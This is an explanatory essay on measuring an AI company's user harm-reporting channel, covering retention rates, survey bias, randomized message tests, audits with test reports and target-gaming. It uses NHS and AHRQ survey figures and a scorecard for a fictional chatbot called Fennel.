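The company should measure both the share of reports and the share of faults that led to a change. If it receives 10,000 reports about 400 faults and fixes only the most common one, which accounts for 3,000 of the reports, it has acted on 30% of reports but 0.25% of faults. Neither figure should reach 100%, because some reports are mistaken and some proposed changes would make the product worse.

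Staff also need a rule for deciding when a fault has returned, since a chatbot's answers vary. If a repaired chatbot still omits a warning in 4% of conversations, a test of 50 conversations will find six or more failures only about 1.4% of the time, so six failures is a reasonable threshold. But a company that retests 400 such faults on each new version would get about six false alarms per version, so staff should repeat the test before reopening a case.

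A form should log which page people left from but not what they had typed, because someone who abandons a report hasn't agreed to send it. Some will have read the form's warning about court orders and sensibly decided to stop.

For anonymous reports, the log should count visits made before the answer is posted separately from visits made after. Someone who checks twice, finds no answer and never comes back has shown more interest than someone who never checks, and the channel has failed her in a different way, by having no answer when she looked.

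### Why a raw repeat rate misleads

The simplest way to measure retention is to count how many earlier reporters file another report. This is misleading because someone who meets no second harm has nothing to report. The raw figure combines two things:

raw repeat rate = share who meet another incident × retention

A company can raise it by making its product more dangerous, as two invented chatbots show.

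| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reporters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Met another incident within a year | 100 | 300 |
| Reported it | 60 | 90 |
| Raw repeat rate | 6% | 9% |
| Retention | 60% | 30% |

B has the higher repeat rate, but its users met three times as many incidents and reported a much smaller share of them.

The company has to ask past reporters whether they met another incident. It could write to the woman with the stomach bleed a year after her report: "Since then, has our chatbot given you an answer that hurt someone or could have?" The message should include a few examples, then ask how serious the incident was, whether she reported it and, if not, why. Seriousness matters because someone who once reported a bleed may reasonably ignore a wrong date. If she reported the second incident to a regulator instead, she has stopped reporting to the company but the public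 still benefits from her report, so staff should count such cases separately.

People who have given up on a channel may also ignore its surveys. Suppose 400 of 1,000 earlier reporters answer a survey, 60 of them met another incident, and 30 of those reported it. Retention appears to be 50%. The company can check this against its own records, which show that 50 of the 1,000 reported again, including 20 who ignored the survey. If the 600 who ignored it met incidents as often as those who answered, 90 of them had something to report and only 20 (22%) reported it. Retention for the whole group is then 50 out of 150, or 33%.

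That correction could go too far, because some of the 600 may have stopped using the chatbot. If only 30 of the 600 encountered another incident, retention is 50 out of 90, or 56%. Checking how many still use the chatbot would narrow the range.

England's health service already asks its staff a question of this kind. In the NHS (2026) survey, run in autumn 2025, 75.36% of staff who had experienced physical violence at work said they or a colleague had reported it. The figure for harassment, bullying or abuse was 54.89%. Both figures exclude people who had nothing to report, as a measure of retention should, but they don't show whether the same person had reported before.

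Answers to such questions can overstate how much gets reported. In an earlier edition of the survey, 89% of staff who had seen an error or near miss said someone had reported it, according to MDDUS's *Fewer NHS staff witnessing mistakes*. Reviews of patients' records have found that reports capture a far smaller share of incidents. Staff can answer only about incidents they noticed, and several people may be thinking of the same report. An AI company can avoid part of this problem by checking its records for the person's second report.

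Knowing how many people encountered an incident can also reverse the ranking of organisations. The trade magazine HSJ described an analysis of the 2016 survey by England's care regulator, in which staff at the worst-rated NHS trusts were the most likely to see potentially harmful errors and the least likely to report them.

### Testing which messages bring people back

Once a company can measure retention, it can check whether answering reporters improves it. Comparing reporters who got an answer with those who didn't is a poor test, because staff tend to answer the most serious reports first. Even if answers had no effect and every reporter encountered another incident, the two groups could report again at different rates because their first reports differed in seriousness.

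| First report | Reported again after an answer | Reported again without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Minor | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All | 220 of 500 (44%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

The 18-percentage-point difference in the last row overstates the effect of an answer, because people with serious reports were keener to report again and also more likely to get an answer. The company could correct for this by looking at serious and minor reports separately, as the other rows do, but it has no record of other differences, such as how strongly each person feels about protecting others.

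The company can account for unrecorded differences between reporters by randomly assigning the kind of answer they get. Half could get a short decision and half a full explanation of what staff found. Everyone should still get the answer the company promised and any warnings about continuing danger.

Sorting people into similar groups before randomly assigning them makes the comparison fairer. Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues (2023) did this in *Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, their trial of the American programme that prompts nurses to report and tells them the results. They sorted 20 nursing units into five blocks of four, matched by type of unit, patients and size, then divided each block at random. An AI company could make a block for each level of severity.

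Berdahl and colleagues also expected some nurses to carry the new habits to units outside the programme. Similarly, chatbot users who got a full explanation could post it online, where people who got only the short decision might read it. The measured difference between the messages' effects would then be smaller than the true difference.

Random assignment makes the raw repeat rate useful again. Both groups should encounter further incidents equally often, so a difference in repeat reports reflects a difference in willingness to report, unless the message changes how people use the product. If the full explanation persuades people to stop asking the chatbot about medicines, they will encounter fewer incidents and have less to report, and the company could mistake the lower repeat rate for a failure. The company can use the survey to check whether this has happened.

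These tests need many people because most don't have a second incident. Suppose 15% do, and a better message raises the share of them who report it from 30% to 40%. The share of everyone in the test who reports again then rises only from 4.5% to 6%, and the company needs about 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it surveys everyone and compares only people who had another incident, it needs about 2,400 in each group. That advantage disappears if fewer than about two thirds of the people with another incident answer the survey.

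### What hospitals and employers measure now

The NHS staff survey is the largest regular source of figures on how staff think their employers handle reports. The 2025 results include responses from 751,088 staff at 206 trusts, about half of those invited. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement.

| My organisation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages staff to report errors, near misses and incidents | 86.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
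| Acts on reports so that the events don't happen again | 67.4% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Gives staff feedback about changes made after reports | 59.9% | 61.0% | 61.3% | 61.0% |
| Treats staff involved in an incident fairly | 58.2% | 59.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% |

None of these measures has moved by more than two points in four years. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, sees a significant disconnect between what organisations tell staff about reporting and how staff expect to be treated. The 27-point gap between the share of staff who agree that reporting is encouraged and the share who agree that treatment is fair supports this view, although the 41% who didn't agree that treatment is fair may include people with no firm view. Results also differ widely between types of trust. At community trusts, 75.91% of staff believed that their organisation acts on reports, compared with 54.79% at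 ambulance trusts.

Someone who has never filed a report can answer all four questions, so the questions measure reputation. An AI company could put the same questions to all its users and to people who have reported. If reporters give worse answers than everyone else, the channel is disappointing the people who try it. The wording should stay the same from year to year. Patient Safety Learning's *Still not safe to speak up* points out that the NHS changed its questions in 2022, which prevents a like-for-like comparison with 2021.

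The main American survey, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), covered 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals in 2024. According to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, 64% gave favourable answers about whether leaders treat staff fairly after mistakes, learn from those mistakes and support the people involved. AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* notes that the sample doesn't represent the whole country because hospitals choose whether to submit their results. Hospitals could submit newer results in June 2026, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026), but AHRQ still lists the 2024 report as current.

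Survey respondents also state how many reports they have filed in the past year, but their answers are hard to interpret. In Portuguese hospitals, 78% of staff had filed none, according to *Portuguese cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the hospital survey on patient safety*. In eight Bangladeshi hospitals, 28.4% of nurses had filed none, according to *Nurses’ knowledge and practice on patient safety in tertiary medical college hospitals*. Of the two Bangladeshi hospitals with the best overall scores for safety culture, the one that scored 65% had the highest share of nurses who had filed no reports (39.1%), while the one that scored 63% had a share of only 21.4%. Nurses at the higher-scoring hospital may have seen fewer incidents or left more of them unreported.

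Research on workplace hotlines also gives reason not to treat a low number of reports as good news. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that more internal reports are a sign that managers are trying to deal with trouble before it leads to lawsuits, and not necessarily a sign of more problems. Firms with more reports also received fewer and smaller government fines, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Firms that were growing fast or had weak internal controls used their hotlines less.

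Better management could explain both the reports and the lack of fines, so these findings don't prove that a hotline prevents trouble. They also don't show how many reports an AI company should aim for.

The SAFE Loop trial measures both reporting and harm. Its two main outcomes are the number of reports about each unit's chosen problem per 1,000 patient-days and the number of contributing causes described in each report. Before the trial, nurses filed 2.26 reports per 1,000 patient-days, and Berdahl and colleagues expected reports to describe an average of 0.70 causes each. They also planned to survey nurses' attitudes, ask how many minutes their last report took, and search the records of 1,520 hospital stays for medication errors.

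The programme's 2022 pilot shows that even well-chosen measures can miss what a channel achieves. Reports about the drug cabinet, the problem the nurses had chosen, fell from 18 in six months to 8, and the number of causes per report fell from about 1.1 to 0.95. On the trial's two main outcomes, the pilot described in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* would have looked like a failure, despite the causes its interviews uncovered. An AI company that learns most from follow-up questions should therefore record what they reveal, as well as what people wrote on the form.

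AI channels have published some figures, but not necessarily the ones a reporter would want. For example, the AI Incident Database shows how many incidents each contributor has added, but nobody can work out from those totals how long its editors take to reply. An outsider can find out by submitting reports and timing the replies.

### Auditing a channel with test reports

In a test-report audit, someone submits reports whose correct handling is already known and records any response. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did a simple version when it sent OpenAI 20 reports from one account on one day. A stronger audit would spread its reports over several weeks and many ordinary accounts, because staff could easily recognise a burst of reports from a new account and give it special treatment.

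The auditors first find real faults that they can reproduce, such as a missing warning about ibuprofen. They write reports that vary in length, language and technical detail. A few should describe harmless answers, to test whether staff check reports or simply accept them all. For each report, the auditors note when the receipt came, whether staff classified the fault correctly and whether they gave reasons for their decision. If the company announces a fix, the auditors ask the chatbot the original question again many times.

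The audit's precision depends on the number of test reports. If 11 of 20 reports (55%) get a reasoned answer, the true share could plausibly be from 34% to 74%. With 200 reports and the same share answered, the range narrows to between 48% and 62%.

Test reports also take up staff time that could go to people who have been hurt. At ten minutes each, 200 tests would take about 33 hours. Auditors shouldn't invent an injury, because staff might put a false emergency ahead of a real one, and a made-up report could fall outside the company's promise not to punish reporters. It is safer to describe a real fault truthfully, without claiming any harm. A senior manager who doesn't handle reports can approve the audit in advance, and the auditors can hand over their case numbers afterwards so that staff can remove the tests from their statistics.

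An audit can't measure retention, because auditors report again whenever their plan requires it.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

People who are given a numerical target often find a way to meet it without doing the work it is meant to measure. The researchers behind the hotline study wrote in a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, that compliance officers had told them many executives had a "goal" of zero reports. A company can meet that goal by not telling staff that the hotline exists. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

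A full set of procedures can give the same false reassurance. According to *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, such systems may make a company appear to follow the rules while misconduct is widespread inside it.

An AI company that rewards staff for deciding 95% of cases within three months will probably see a cluster of rejections in the last week before the deadline. Publishing the share of objections that succeed would expose hasty decisions. Other measures also need to be read together. The share of faults fixed is more informative alongside the share of fixed faults that return, and a low rate of abandoned forms is good only if the reports are detailed enough to use.

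Retention, the share of people who report again when they meet another incident, can rise even when a reporting form gets worse. Suppose 1,000 people use a simple form, 15% of them meet another incident, and 30% of those report it. The company gets 45 repeat reports. A harder form drives away all but the 200 most determined people. If 15% of them meet another incident and 70% of those report it, retention has more than doubled, but the company gets only 21 repeat reports. The company should therefore publish the number of people who reported as well as the retention rate.

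### A scorecard for an invented channel

Suppose the maker of Fennel, the fictional chatbot, publishes a scorecard for reports filed between January and March. The company allows three months for decisions and then follows people until the end of December. Of the 12,000 reports, 1,000 were anonymous, and the other 11,000 came from 10,000 people the channel could identify.

| Measure | Count | Result |
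|---|---|---|
| Abandoned forms | 8,000 of 20,000 | 40% |
| Receipt within 7 days | 11,880 of 12,000 | 99%, with a median under one minute |
| Injury reports read by a person within 5 working days | 108 of 120 | 90% |
| Reasoned outcome within 3 months, by the company's count | 9,600 of 12,000 | 80% |
| Answers that outside readers judged to give real reasons | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Test reports that got a reasoned outcome | 33 of 60 | 55% |
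| Reports leading to a verified change | 4,200 of 12,000 | 35% |
| Faults leading to a verified change | 60 of 400 | 15% |
| Faults fixed by June that returned within 6 months | 9 of 50 | 18% |
| Anonymous reporters who opened their answer | 210 of 600 | 35% |
| Identified reporters who reported again | 500 of 10,000 | 5% |
| Estimated retention | 500 of 1,000 to 1,600 | 31% to 50% |
| Reported again after a full explanation | 280 of 5,000 | 5.6% |
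| Reported again after a short decision | 220 of 5,000 | 4.4% |

According to the log, 5,000 of the 8,000 people abandoned the form at the question about which version of Fennel they had used. The company already has that information, so it can remove the question and fill in the answer itself.

**Receipts and first reading.** Software sends the receipts, so the 99% figure shows only that the software works. The next line matters more because it shows that twelve people who reported an injury waited more than five working days for anyone to read their reports. Staff should find out why in each case.

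**Reasoned outcomes.** The company counted 80%, but outside readers found real reasons in only three quarters of the answers they checked, which lowers the figure to about 60%. The test reports gave a result of 55%, with a plausible range of 42% to 67%, which includes the lower figure but not the company's.

Staff fixed the faults with the most reports. Repaired faults averaged 70 reports each, while the 340 unrepaired faults averaged 23. This is a sensible order unless some of the unrepaired faults are rare but dangerous, so the company should check how many of them appear in the 120 injury reports.

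**Returning faults.** Seven of the nine faults came back with the same new version. The company had the saved conversations but ran them only after the release. Running them beforehand would have caught all seven.

Another 90 anonymous reporters looked for their answer before it was ready and never came back. If they had all returned later, the share would have been 50%. The submission page gave no date for checking again, and adding one would take almost no work.

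The raw return rate of 5% understates retention because most of the 10,000 reporters had nothing more to report. Of the 2,500 who answered a survey, 400 (16%) had come across another incident. If the rest came across incidents at the same rate, 1,600 people had something more to report, and the 500 who reported again were 31% of them. If the rest came across incidents half as often, the figure is 50%. Either way, at least half of the people who had another incident to report did not report it.

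The company chose at random who would get a full explanation, so the explanation probably caused the difference of 1.2 points (plausible range 0.3 to 2.1). If 1,600 people encountered another incident, the explanation raised retention from about 28% to 35%. The company got 60 more repeat reports from the people who received the explanation.
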